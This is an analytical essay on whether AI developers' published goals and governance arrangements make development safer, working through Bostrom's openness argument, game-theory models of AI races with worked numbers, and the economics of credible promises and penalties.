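# Public disclosure of AI developers' goals and governance as a safety measure

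## The claim that publishing goals and governance makes AI development safer

Companies that build advanced AI publish mission statements, charters, and accounts of who sits on their boards and who can remove board members. Some writers on AI governance hold that publishing this information can itself make the technology safer, because it changes how employees, investors, governments and rival developers behave. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, made this claim in a short paragraph at the end of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2017. A first version appeared as a technical report of the institute (Bostrom, 2016).

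Bostrom calls openness about "values, goals, and governance structures" "generally welcome" for three reasons. It "should tend to" shift support towards projects whose goals appeal to a wide range of people (the support claim). It "might" also foster trust (the trust claim) and reduce the pressure on developers to compromise safety for competitive advantage (the pressure claim). His wording is firmer for the support claim than for the other two.

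Bostrom relied on plausible reasoning and presented no data for any of the three. He called the conclusions of the whole article "tentative and preliminary", so the three are best treated as hypotheses.

### What each claim says

The support claim is that disclosure helps projects with broadly attractive aims gain on the others. If every developer publishes its aims, people can use them to decide where to work, what to fund or whom to license. Bostrom does not say who these people are or how much their support would matter. Earlier in the article, he separates the control problem (making AI systems do what their designers intend) from the political problem (getting whoever holds such systems to use them for the common good). Support for well-meaning projects bears directly on the political problem, but it helps with control only if those projects are also careful, and a project could easily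 have generous aims and poor safeguards.

Bostrom wrote only a clause about trust. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains the mechanism more fully. It argues that openness about beliefs, actions and plans makes a developer that is deciding whether to cooperate on safety less worried that others are behaving irresponsibly. The developer also has less to gain by not cooperating and more reason to believe what others say about themselves. The paper's suggested ways to be open include publicising decision-making principles and processes, explaining why a system was or was not released, and letting outsiders visit the laboratory. It does not call for openness about everything, and it acknowledges that safety, security, ethics or law will rule some of it out.

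The background to the pressure claim is the race to the bottom, in which rivals each lower their safety precautions because the others do or might. Bostrom gives the example of a team that has a working advanced system and needs six more months to design, build and test the means of controlling it. If its competitors are close behind, the team may lose its lead during those months, and with it any influence over what happens next. If there are many competitors, at least one is likely to go ahead without adequate safeguards, and it is harder for them all to agree not to. The same problem arises when safety reduces performance. A team whose safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one can accept the slower speed only if it is far enough ahead.

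This worry persists in recent papers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, defines competitive dynamics in much the same way, as developers or states rushing to build and deploy AI for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the point about the least careful competitor and cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

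### Why a stake in a rival's success should matter

Bostrom expects less pressure because a developer who would still gain from a rival's success has less reason to work against that rival. In an earlier passage on sharing the benefits of AI, he says that the more developers and their backers feel they would share in the benefits even if they lost the race, the less motive they have to put speed before safety.

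In an example with invented numbers, a developer with one careful rival values a safe win of its own at 100 and a disaster at 0. If it completes its safety work, it wins half the time, always safely. If it skips the work, it wins 70 per cent of the time, but one in five of those wins ends in disaster. If a win by the rival is worth nothing to the developer, skipping the work yields 0.7 × 0.8 × 100 = 56 and completing it yields 50, so the developer skips it. If the rival's win is worth 60 to the developer, perhaps because the rival will share the proceeds, skipping yields 56 + 0.3 × 60 = 74 and completing the work yields 50 + 0.5 × 60 = 80, so self-interest favours completing it. This holds whenever the developer values the rival's win at more than 30.

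In this calculation, a rival's published charter can change the developer's decision only by changing its estimate of what it would get if the rival won. A credible statement that the benefits will go to everyone raises that estimate, while one that they will go to a single country or set of shareholders lowers it. The pressure claim therefore holds only for openness about goals that rivals find acceptable, a condition Bostrom leaves implicit in his paragraph.

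Besides publication, he recommends in the same paragraph measures that align developers' incentives, particularly late in the race: cross-holdings of stock, joint research ventures, formal or informal pledges of collaboration, and endorsement of the principle that advanced AI should serve only the common good. In a note, he adds that a trusted neutral third party could monitor progress at different organisations, help them coordinate at key points and perhaps arbitrate their disputes.

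Bostrom does not rank these measures, though they work quite differently. Owning a rival's shares lets the owner benefit from the rival's success, whatever anyone has said, while endorsing a principle changes only what the endorser has said. A large one-way holding already exists. Google, which competes with the AI company Anthropic, held a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the price of Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That stake gives Google a reason to welcome Anthropic's success, but gives Anthropic no matching reason to welcome Google's.

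Later writers repeated the argument but added conditions. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) argues that developers would benefit from one another's success, and so perhaps race less, to the extent that commitments to responsible development and to distributing the benefits are "widely implemented", which requires more than publishing them. OpenAI has applied similar reasoning to itself. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it cites its promise to assist other organisations instead of racing them late in development, and its cap on shareholders' returns, as ways of aligning its incentives with a good outcome.

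### Why other kinds of openness got a different verdict

Most of Bostrom's article is about openness in the more usual sense, releasing source code and scientific results, and he is much warier of that. If every team has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data. More teams are then close to the leader, which loses the lead time it would need to pause or to choose a slower, safer design. He allows that this risk is smaller early on, since anything released long before the critical stage would probably have spread by then anyway.

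Bostrom sees both benefits and drawbacks in openness about capabilities. If outsiders know how advanced systems are and how fast developers expect to progress, governments and the public can prepare, and forecasts of the risks improve. But he also points to a simple model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which such knowledge makes the race between developers worse. Slides by Bostrom (2017) from January of that year list the kinds of openness and put only capability in brackets.

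He thought it "unambiguously good" to share safety techniques, provided that doing so doesn't reveal too much else. Sharing goals looks nearly as good in his analysis. A statement of goals gives competitors no algorithms, so it doesn't narrow the gap between them the way published code does. He judged openness about goals and safety measures to be plausibly positive, whether one cares about people now alive or about all future generations equally. He did not say the same of openness about code, science or capabilities.

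Separating these effects takes four categories, and even a sensible grouping into fewer can obscure the differences. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, divided information about AI development into technical (papers, data, code) and strategic (goals, forecasts and timelines, the make-up of ethics boards), and summarised Bostrom as favouring openness about the strategic kind. But Bostrom's 2017 article describes a danger as well as a benefit in openness about forecasts and timelines.

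### Four kinds of disclosure

Goal disclosure means publishing what a developer is trying to achieve and for whom. For example, the OpenAI Charter, which Euronews (2026) dates to 2018, gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Charter defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building such a system first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This commitment closely matches the pledge of collaboration on Bostrom's list. More recently, OpenAI's chief executive set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026)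 and promised to be transparent about when, how and why they change.

Governance disclosure means publishing who controls the developer, who can overrule whom, and what legal duties bind its leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, does this in detail. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election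 of the remaining directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the filing also covers succession, with the board splitting into three groups serving staggered three-year terms once most of the founders and their special shares are gone.

Capability disclosure means publishing how advanced a developer's systems are or how fast it expects to progress. The same filing contains some of this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as having AI systems improve AI systems, and says the company tells investors it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A competitor who reads the filing therefore learns about both the trust and the plan, and on Bostrom's reasoning the two could have opposite effects on that competitor.

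Conduct disclosure means publishing what safety work a developer did, what its tests found and what went wrong. An example is the system card OpenAI released with GPT-4 in 2023, which described the model's risks and the testing done before release. Bostrom does not treat conduct disclosure as a separate category. His remarks on safety techniques come closest, but publishing a method for controlling AI systems is different from publishing a record of whether a company used it.

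### The chain from publication to safety

For publication to make AI development safer, five things have to happen in order.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its goals or its lines of control in enough detail to judge them | Audits of what developers publish; disclosure laws and the filings they produce |
| Accuracy | The text matches what the developer intends and how it is really run | Comparison of documents with later conduct; company histories |
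| Belief | Rivals, staff, investors or the public take the text to be true | Theory of credible promises; surveys; experiments on trust |
| Action | They behave differently because they believe it | Hiring, investment and purchases; rivals' recorded responses |
| Safety | Their behaviour leads to more careful development | Game-theory models; experiments on racing; company histories |

The links differ somewhat between the three claims. The support claim requires people who can give labour, money or permission to believe the disclosure and act on it. The pressure claim requires the same of rival developers, who know the industry well and have good reason to read a competitor's charter sceptically. A survey showing that the public likes a company's mission is therefore some evidence for the support claim but almost none for the pressure claim.

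A developer can disclose a governance arrangement without revealing how much it binds the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which introduced the company's trust in 2023, explained that sufficiently large supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but did not specify how large. Before the 2026 filing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that without the details, nobody outside could tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

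Disclosure can do harm if the accuracy link fails. If a developer's stated goals are false and people believe and act on them, support goes to the wrong project and rivals relax when they should not. A longer chain is also less likely to hold. If each link had a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about one time in three.

Competitive pressure may also explain why openness and care occur together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that racing will promote secrecy. If so, developers under little competitive pressure will tend to be both more open and more careful, and a study that finds the two together does not show that openness caused the care. Models and experiments can avoid this problem because their designers control what each player knows, but the players are not companies with investors and a product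 to ship. Company histories cover real developers but usually lack a comparison case.

The link between disclosure and safety is the hardest to observe, because nobody can count the accidents that a published charter prevented. The closest proxies an outsider can measure are the time a developer spends on testing, the releases it delays and the safeguards it keeps when a rival drops them.

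## Game-theory models of AI races

The pressure claim depends on how a developer would feel about a rival's success, which race models represent as a number. The model behind Bostrom's warning about capabilities first appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which works out how careful competing teams would be under different conditions. The model is simple enough to follow step by step, and several later models extend it.

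### The basic race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

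A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. For example, a developer that values its own success at 100 and its rival's at 60 has an enmity of 0.4. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

μ measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.4, that gain is two and a half times the largest possible difference in capability, so a reckless team can easily beat a more capable one. If μ is 10, a team gains very little by being reckless.

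Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is εes/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, from the extra risk of disaster in cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en).

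If each team knows only its own capability (private information), a stronger team can be more careful. A team with capability x wins if the other n − 1 teams are all weaker, which happens with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing gains against losses in the same way gives a precaution level of s = x/(en − e + 1), so the weakest teams take the fewest precautions.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the leader and the runner-up. When the leader's safety is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ to match the leader. Winning at that safety level is worth s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These values are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without provoking a challenge. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe. The gap between the top two of n teams averages μ/(n+1).

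Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the risk of disaster:

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en) | μ < en |
| Each its own | 1 − nμ/((n+1)(en − e + 1)) | μ < en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) | μ < e |

Above these ranges, the risk is zero if nobody knows any capability. Under the other two conditions, the risk keeps falling as μ rises but never reaches zero.

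With two teams and μ = 0.4, the formulas give:

| Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| e = 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

These risks are very high because μ is low. They are useful for comparing conditions, and nobody should read them as forecasts.

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column, as Bostrom's argument requires. The risk is lowest when teams have no information, but learning more does not always raise it, contrary to what the paper's abstract suggests. At e = 0.5, moving from private to public information lowers the risk from 0.82 to 0.73. When μ is below e, public information is never more dangerous than private information, and the two are equally dangerous only at e = 1.

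The order reverses when capability counts for more. With μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the risk is zero when teams have no information, 0.19 with private information and 0.23 with public information. Armstrong and colleagues explain that under private information only weak teams take risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. Under public information, it is enough for the top two teams to be close in capability, and at high μ this is more likely than every team being weak.

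### Disclosing goals and capabilities together

In this model, disclosing goals affects e, and disclosing capabilities affects what the teams know. One document can disclose both, as Anthropic's share filing does. Armstrong and his co-authors don't work out the combined effect, but it follows from their formulas.

In a race where nobody knows any team's capability and enmity e is 1, the risk is 1 − μ/n. If a developer publishes a document that lowers enmity but also makes capabilities public, the risk becomes 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) at the new value of e. This is lower than the original risk only if e falls below n/(n+1), which is 2/3 for two teams. In the example with μ = 0.4, a fall in enmity to 0.8 raises the risk from 0.80 to 0.83. A fall to 0.5 reduces the risk to 0.73, but publishing the goals without the capabilities would have reduced it to 0.60.

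The result is more favourable if each team already knows its own capability. When enmity is 1 and μ is low, private and public information are equally dangerous, so disclosure reduces the risk if it lowers enmity at all. At μ = 2, revealing capabilities raises the risk from 0.33 to 0.42 if enmity stays at 1, and enmity has to fall to about 0.76 to bring the risk back to 0.33.

Private information is probably the better starting assumption for today's developers. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) described teams as in effect ignorant even of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A company that tests its own models every few months knows much more than that, though it may still misjudge how much work remains.

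If capabilities stay private, however, disclosing goals reduces risk only slightly when μ is low. In the example, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 0.87 to 0.82, and even as enmity approaches zero, the risk falls only to 0.73. At low μ, the teams' scores are so close that a team that adds a little safety is likely to lose to a weaker, less careful one. Even with goodwill toward that rival, the team still has reason to fear what the rival will do.

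Publishing goals that rivals dislike raises e instead. With public capabilities and μ = 0.4, increasing e from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the risk from 0.73 to 0.83.

This reasoning assumes that publishing a document can change enmity. In the model, enmity (e) is a fixed number that every team knows, and no team decides whether to publish anything. The paper suggests reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. Publishing goals might help with some of these, but it is a much weaker step than a merger.

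### How much a small lead counts

The most artificial feature of the 2013 model is that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the same choices and payoffs for its two states, but a lead in score only raises a state's chance of winning. A state wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning at m = 1 and a 95 per cent chance at m = 6. The 2013 model is the case in which m is infinite.

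Decisive races are generally more dangerous because cutting corners improves the odds of winning more. Decisiveness also determines whether revealing capabilities helps. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply to win. In an example with enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, making capabilities public rather than private raises the risk when m is above about 6 and lowers it below that. It is still at least as safe for a state not to know its own capability as to know it privately.

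It is hard to say which side of that line AI development is on. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one and low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works. If the next generation of systems comes mostly from scaling up the current one, then by their reasoning the race would probably be decisive and revealing capabilities would be dangerous. If it depends on new ideas, revealing capabilities would be safer.

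They illustrate the model with four historical cases:

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap with the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | Low risk: South Africa's secret nuclear programme | High risk: the missile race of the 1950s |
| Capabilities public | High risk: the space race after Sputnik | Low risk: states that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

The Sputnik case fits the model well. The United States had given its satellite programme low priority, then launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union publicly demonstrated its lead. The missile case is harder to interpret. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, hoping the Americans would give up, but the Americans built faster. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Emery-Xu and his co-authors treat this as a race with private information,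 because the Soviet Union had not backed its claims with a demonstration. But the US Air Force believed it was far behind, which under public information should have made it compete less. Four cases chosen to illustrate a model are weak evidence for it, and none of these involves companies.

In a more recent model, from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the reward for racing also depends on uncertainty. Two countries choose between racing and a moratorium on superintelligence. A country that loses safely receives 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so W has the same role as enmity. If a country races at the paper's standard safety level while an equally capable rival pauses, its chance of winning rises from 50 per cent to 57 per cent when technological uncertainty is 0.5, and to 95 per cent when it is 0.05.

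The 2013 model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and his co-authors relax this assumption by making overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's precautions. The race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, because each side takes on the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit. In the earlier example with two teams, μ = 0.4, an infinitely decisive race and nobody knowing any capability, weighting winner and loser equally gives a risk of 0.90 at e = 1 and 0.70 at e = 0.5. When only the winner counts, the risks are 0.80 and 0.60. Reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk by 0.20 in both cases, so the case for goal disclosure still holds, at least under this information condition.

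### Watching a rival over time

Armstrong and his co-authors add in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which makes agreements between teams harder to reach. Their model can't show this effect because each team chooses its safety level once and never sees how the others respond.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two AI firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wrote the paper in September 2026, shortly after Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Each firm continually chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (full speed), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit grows with its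 own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

Whether firms restrain themselves depends first on how dangerous it is for AI development to get ahead of safety. If the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is intermediate, firms may end up either racing or restraining themselves. If it is high, restraint is still an equilibrium, but racing forever is not.

Suppose that profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both firms race, safety research moves at half of full speed, and the annual risk is constant once capabilities outrun safety. From a level start, both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety research than by racing if the risk exceeds (1 − 0.5) × 20, or 10 per cent a year. That alone doesn't make restraint stable, because each firm would still like to pull ahead while the other holds back.

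Restraint lasts only if each firm quickly notices when the other breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until deployment. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes cheating more tempting. They conclude that transparency about internal capabilities makes restraint easier to sustain.

This is close to the opposite of the 2013 paper's main result, but the two are compatible. A team that knows a rival's capability can judge how few precautions it can get away with in a one-off race, whereas in a continuing race it can use the same knowledge to check whether the rival is still holding back. Capability disclosure is therefore more promising once developers have some restraint to preserve. If the danger to the firms themselves is too low for restraint to be stable, the model gives no reason to expect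 transparency to create it.

Goals also enter this model, but only in a footnote. The firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they gave any weight to other people's losses, restraint would be easier to sustain. A developer that believed its rival cared about those losses would have more reason to expect the rival to hold back, so goal disclosure has a benefit that doesn't depend on enmity.

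### Finding out who cuts corners

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models two teams that go through many rounds of development and share the income from their products in each round. A team that skips safety work moves faster and saves money, but with probability p others discover this conduct and the team earns nothing for that round. Disclosing conduct raises p, because published test results and incident reports make unsafe work harder to hide.

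In the paper, the income to share in a round is 4, safety work costs 1 and an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. The teams share the income in proportion to their speed. Without detection, a safe team facing an unsafe one earns 4 × 1/2.5 − 1 = 0.6, and the unsafe team earns 4 × 1.5/2.5 = 2.4. If others find out about the unsafe team, which happens with probability p, the safe team takes the whole 4. On average, the safe team earns 0.6 + 2.4p and the unsafe team earns 2.4 − 2.4p. Both earn 1.5 when p = 0.375.

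Two safe teams earn 1 each, but either could earn 2.4 − 2.4p by switching to unsafe work, where p is the chance that unsafe work is caught. Switching therefore pays until p reaches about 0.58. If its rival is already unsafe, a team earns more by working safely once p is above about 0.43. Between those two values, each team does best in a single round by doing the opposite of what the other does. Disclosure that catches half of all unsafe work would therefore leave some of it profitable.

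These figures leave out the prize for finishing the race, which can outweigh them. The paper sets the prize at 10,000. If the race lasts 100 rounds, a team that skips safety while its rival doesn't will win a prize worth 150 for each round it works. Even with a 60 per cent chance of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, the team averages 60 a round, compared with 51 if it stays safe. This is true even if others are certain to find out, because the team would lose the income from its products but not the prize. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing per round, and Han and colleagues find that monitoring largely determines how the teams behave.

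Conduct disclosure is therefore least effective in a short race with a large prize, the situation that worried Bostrom most. It would be more effective if an exposed team could also lose the prize, for instance because a regulator withdrew its permission to operate. In the model, an unsafe team also has no reason to report on itself, since it can only lose from exposure. p therefore rises only if somebody else reveals the conduct or a rule requires the team to do so.

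In one of the paper's strategies, a team starts safe and then copies what its rival did in the previous round. When detection is unlikely and the prize is distant, this strategy withstands unsafe teams under a wider range of conditions than unconditional safety does. It requires each team to see what the other has done, and disclosing conduct is one way to make that possible.

Han and his co-authors find that more monitoring can reduce social welfare in the model when the race is long and the risk of a setback is small, because it discourages profitable risk-taking. But they measure welfare as the average payoff of the teams in the race, leaving out other people who might be hurt, so the result is weak evidence about whether society should want less disclosure. Experimenters have since turned a related race into a game for human players, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game's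 rules to more than two companies.

### Sharing the winner's gains

One way to share the benefits of AI is a windfall clause, in which developers agree in advance to donate much of their profits from AI if those profits are extremely large. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a clause to the 2013 model.

Under the clause, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. The model also includes a donation enmity d, which measures how much the firms dislike the recipients, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity between the firms by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), so giving away half the prize halves enmity when d is 0 and has no effect when d is 1.

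Suppose the firms in the two-team example with μ = 0.4, e = 1 and public capabilities pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2. Enmity falls to 0.56 and the risk of disaster from 0.87 to 0.76. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.07 to 0.16, because the prize's better chance of surviving more than makes up for the firm's smaller share. This is why Bova and colleagues find that firms often gain by joining, and gain most when the race is dangerous. In their standard case (two firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5), firms do better by pledging the entire prize than by having no clause, as long as donation enmity is at most about 0.4.

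They also argue that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned one another's capabilities. But by their equations, in the standard case, with the whole prize pledged and a donation enmity of 0.4, the leader would be better off without the clause in about 72 per cent of races. In 56 per cent of races, withdrawal would do no harm because the leader is so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway. In the other 16 per cent, it would make the race less safe. The firms could prevent this by agreeing on a smaller pledge, since in the model there is always one that keeps the leader completely safe and leaves it better off than having no clause. However, they would have to renegotiate during the race.

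The windfall clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and it works only if competitors expect the winner to pay. A mission statement that promises to benefit everyone resembles a windfall clause with no figure for τ and no named recipients. Even rivals who believed the statement was sincere would find it hard to tell how much it should lower their enmity.

### When rivals differ

Most of these models treat the competitors as interchangeable. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues ran Han and colleagues' game on networks in which each team competes only with its neighbours. Placing teams on a regular grid, where each had the same number of rivals, made almost no difference. Unsafe behaviour became less common under nearly all conditions in networks where a few teams had very many connections and most had few.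 This result is encouraging for an industry with many small firms around a few large ones, but less relevant to a handful of frontier developers that all compete directly with one another.

The effect of enmity can depend on differences in capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states deciding when to use a risky new technology. In its model, a laggard waits until it has caught up with the leader if it is only moderately hostile, or if it is hostile but not very capable. If so, lowering enmity should matter most when the developer in second place is both hostile and strong.

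Enmity is unlikely to be the same on both sides, especially if only one developer publishes its goals. If developers A and B have an enmity of 1 towards each other, μ is 0.4, and neither knows its own or the other's capability, the 2013 model gives a risk of 0.80. If A then publishes goals that B finds fairly attractive, B's enmity might fall to 0.5 while A's stays at 1. Solving the model with these unequal values gives a risk of 0.71. This is less than half the reduction they would achieve if both enmities fell to 0.5, which would bring the risk down to 0.60.

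Both developers become more careful. Safety rises from 0.20 to 0.31 for B and from 0.20 to 0.27 for A. But B now minds losing less, so it gives up more speed than A, and A's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 per cent. A's expected payoff rises from 0.10 to 0.16. A would gain just as much by publishing false goals if B believed them, so B has good reason to doubt what A publishes.

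## When a published promise can be believed

In the 2013 race model, a developer can gain by publishing attractive goals that it doesn't hold. In the example where only developer A publishes, A gains 0.06 by lying, on a scale where its own safe win is worth 1. Lying therefore benefits A unless it expects to lose more than 0.06 as a result. If a safe win were worth $500 billion, the gain would be $30 billion. A developer risks far less than that by posting a mission statement on its website, so readers need some other reason to believe it.

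### Statements that cost nothing

A statement is cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it or going back on it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied cheap talk between two people, one of whom knows a fact and sends a message about it to the other, who then makes a decision that affects them both. They found that cheap talk can carry information, but less of it the further apart the two people's interests are.

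Their standard example can be adapted to AI developers. Suppose a developer's carefulness is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. Outsiders want to give the developer support equal to its carefulness, but the developer wants 0.1 more than that. It can credibly tell them only whether its carefulness is above or below 0.3. Outsiders then give support equal to the average carefulness of that group, which is 0.65 for the upper group and 0.15 for the lower. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by misreporting. On any finer scale, some developers would exaggerate. If a developer wants 0.25 more support than its carefulness deserves, or as much as it can get, it can't credibly tell outsiders anything about its carefulness.

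How much a charter reveals therefore depends on who reads it. Careful and careless developers would both benefit if their rivals relaxed, so a rival learns almost nothing from the text. Job applicants may learn a little more, because a careless developer has some reason to be honest with them: safety-minded engineers it hires may later object to its releases. This strengthens the support claim more than the pressure claim, but not by much, because a company short of skilled staff may put up with their objections.

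### When a promise separates developers

Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how a demanding action can reveal information that a claim alone can't. Employers can't observe ability directly, but if able people find education easier than others do, employers can infer ability from a degree, even if the course taught nothing useful. With a published promise, most of the burden comes later, when the developer would like to break it.

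Suppose half of all developers are careful, half are careless, and outsiders can't tell them apart. Each can promise to delay any release that fails its safety tests. A developer gets support worth 20 if readers are certain it will keep the promise, and proportionately less if they are unsure. A careful developer loses 5 by keeping the promise, because it would have done most of the work anyway, while a careless one loses 30, because it depends on speed.

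If developers lose nothing by breaking the promise, all of them make it and the careless ones break it. Readers know this, so they give the promise a 50 per cent chance of being kept, and each developer gets support worth 10. The promise can't become more informative by itself, because if only careful developers made it, a careless one could gain 20 by copying the text.

Now suppose that a developer that breaks its promise may have to pay a penalty. What matters to a careless developer is the expected penalty, the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that follows:

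| Expected penalty for a breach | Careless developers who make the promise | Share of promises that developers keep |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | All | 50% |
| 15 | One in three | 75% |
| More than 20 | None | 100% |

When the expected penalty is 15 and a third of careless developers promise, a careless developer does equally well by promising or staying silent. Above an expected penalty of 20, it always loses money by promising. If investigators catch half of all breaches, the penalty itself must exceed 40 for the expected penalty to exceed 20.

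A penalty can also improve safety without distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. If a careless developer lost 15 instead of 30 by keeping the promise, any expected penalty above 15 would lead it to make the promise and keep it. Readers could no longer tell from the promise which developers were careful by inclination, but every developer would delay unsafe releases.

Very large penalties, however, discourage even careful developers from making promises, because investigators make mistakes. If investigators wrongly find a careful developer in breach 5 per cent of the time, a penalty of 40 reduces its gain from promising by 2 on average, to 13. If the penalty is above 300, the developer does better to promise nothing.

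A mission statement such as "benefit all of humanity" is compatible with almost any conduct. The chance of proving a breach is therefore close to zero, so no penalty, however large, can make the statement informative.

### What makes a breach costly

Bostrom considered a project that publishes its research freely now but keeps the option of stopping later. Such a project would get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later dangers, but he pointed out that a reversible policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits of advanced AI. If a developer can withdraw a promise as soon as it becomes inconvenient, as some have done, rivals have little reason to rely on it.

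Few promises are completely irreversible, but in practice a promise can hold if withdrawing it takes longer than the temptation to break it lasts. In Bostrom's example of a team that needs six more months for safety work, a promise would hold if it took a year to change, but not if the chief executive could change it in an afternoon. Several arrangements can make breaking a promise slower or more expensive.

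**Legal duties.** *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* suggests that a company could change whom its directors legally serve in order to bind itself to distributing the benefits of AI widely. Courts enforce such a duty only if somebody has the right to sue. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the interests they must consider, even though the corporation's stated purpose is meant to serve the public. Stockholders can also vote to give up public benefit status, by a simple majority unless the company's charter requires more. Laws against false statements are harder for a company to escape because governments can enforce them.

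**Control by people without a financial stake.** Trustees who elect directors, as Anthropic's do, can enforce a promise by replacing a board that breaks it. They have no financial motive to allow a rushed release. But they depend on executives for most of their information, and a confrontation could drive away staff and investors the company needs. Owners can undo the arrangement if they have kept the power to amend it, and whoever chooses new trustees can weaken it less visibly.

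**Outside audit.** An auditor can examine a company's confidential material and report whether the company's claims are accurate. The auditor usually can't punish anyone, so enforcement depends on customers, investors or a regulator acting on the report. A developer can weaken an audit by narrowing its scope, withholding records or hiring a more lenient firm. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* also describes a stronger version, in which the auditing body has government-backed power to impose sanctions.

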